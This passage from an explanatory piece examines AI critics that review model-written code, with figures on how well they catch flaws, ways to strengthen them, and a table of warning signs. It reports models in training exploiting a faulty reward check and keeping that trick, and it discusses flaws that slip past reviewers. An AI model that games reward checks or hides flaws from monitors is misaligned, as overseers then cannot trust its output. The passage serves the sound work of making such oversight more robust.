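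OpenAI watches for this problem by comparing how often its reviewer finds useful issues in code written by Codex and in code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues call this a proxy and report similar effectiveness for both so far. But in a separate test on known issues, the reviewer found a smaller share of the issues in Codex's code than in people's code. That test includes only issues that people had already identified, so it can't detect a shift towards flaws that people miss.

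### Three possible changes

Requiring written working or tests could make more flaws demonstrable. For example, if the model has to explain each part of its program, the critic can attack a false step even without a failing input. If this let the critic demonstrate half of the 180 hidden flaws in the worst case, the share of unflagged programs with flaws would fall from 19.0% to 11.5%.

The developer can also require the critic to supply a failing test, which makes the engineer's decision easier. Wu and colleagues built a system that tries to turn Sashiko's written reports into programs that trigger the reported bug. It succeeded for 49 of 100 reports, and maintainers confirmed 34 of those 49. They confirmed only 9.3% of Sashiko's ordinary reports, but comparing the two rates is unfair because the 49 had already passed a test that wrong reports would normally fail.

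It is better to encourage tests than to reject every critique that lacks one, because a critic may fail to produce a test for a real flaw. On 100 known bugs that people had already triggered, the system produced a matching program for only 64. Suppose the critic in the original example could supply a test for 64% of its genuine critiques, and the engineer accepted exactly those critiques. There would be no false flags, but 12.1% of unflagged programs would be flawed, up from 8.7%. If the engineer also judged critiques without a test as before, that share would be 7.7%.

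**Letting a second model answer the critique** mainly protects sound programs. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 18 of the 27 false alarms across all models and settings pointed to a real defect that the official solution shared. A second model could have replied that the specification didn't require more. Suppose such replies reduced the wrong flags in the original example from 24 to 8, but also persuaded the engineer to drop six correct ones. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 84% to 94%, and the share of unflagged programs with flaws would rise slightly, to 9.2%. A reply can't help when the critic has submitted nothing, so it wouldn't repair the damage from training.

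**Adding random checks.** The engineer picks 60 unflagged programs at random and studies each one thoroughly. In the training table's three cases, this would find about eleven flawed programs in the first, four in the second, and one or none in the third, so the developer could tell the worst case from the best. The study has to use stronger methods than the ordinary review, such as new tests or a formal proof, or it will miss the same flaws.

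Random checks can also improve training if their results count towards the reward. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with a correct one at every tenth step. This mostly repaired the runs that had stopped improving, but accuracy still collapsed in the worst runs unless the correct check was used at every second step. In most cases the models kept the trick that exploited the faulty check and learned to combine it with right answers.

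### Assumptions, warning signs and remedies

| Assumption | Sign that it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws have a short critique that the engineer can check | Thorough study finds flaws that no single example demonstrates | Require written working and tests from the model |
| The critic finds and reports those flaws | It misses bugs that the developer planted, or approves programs without examining them | Use more effort or a different critic, and ask for critiques instead of verdicts |
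| The engineer accepts genuine critiques | Critiques go unanswered, or the engineer dismisses known bugs | Ask the critic for a failing test |
| The engineer rejects wrong critiques | Many flagged programs prove sound on a second look | Let a second model reply |
| Recall stays the same during training | Flags become rarer, but random checks find as many flaws as before | Keep up the random checks, retrain the critic on new programs, and pause training if recall keeps falling |
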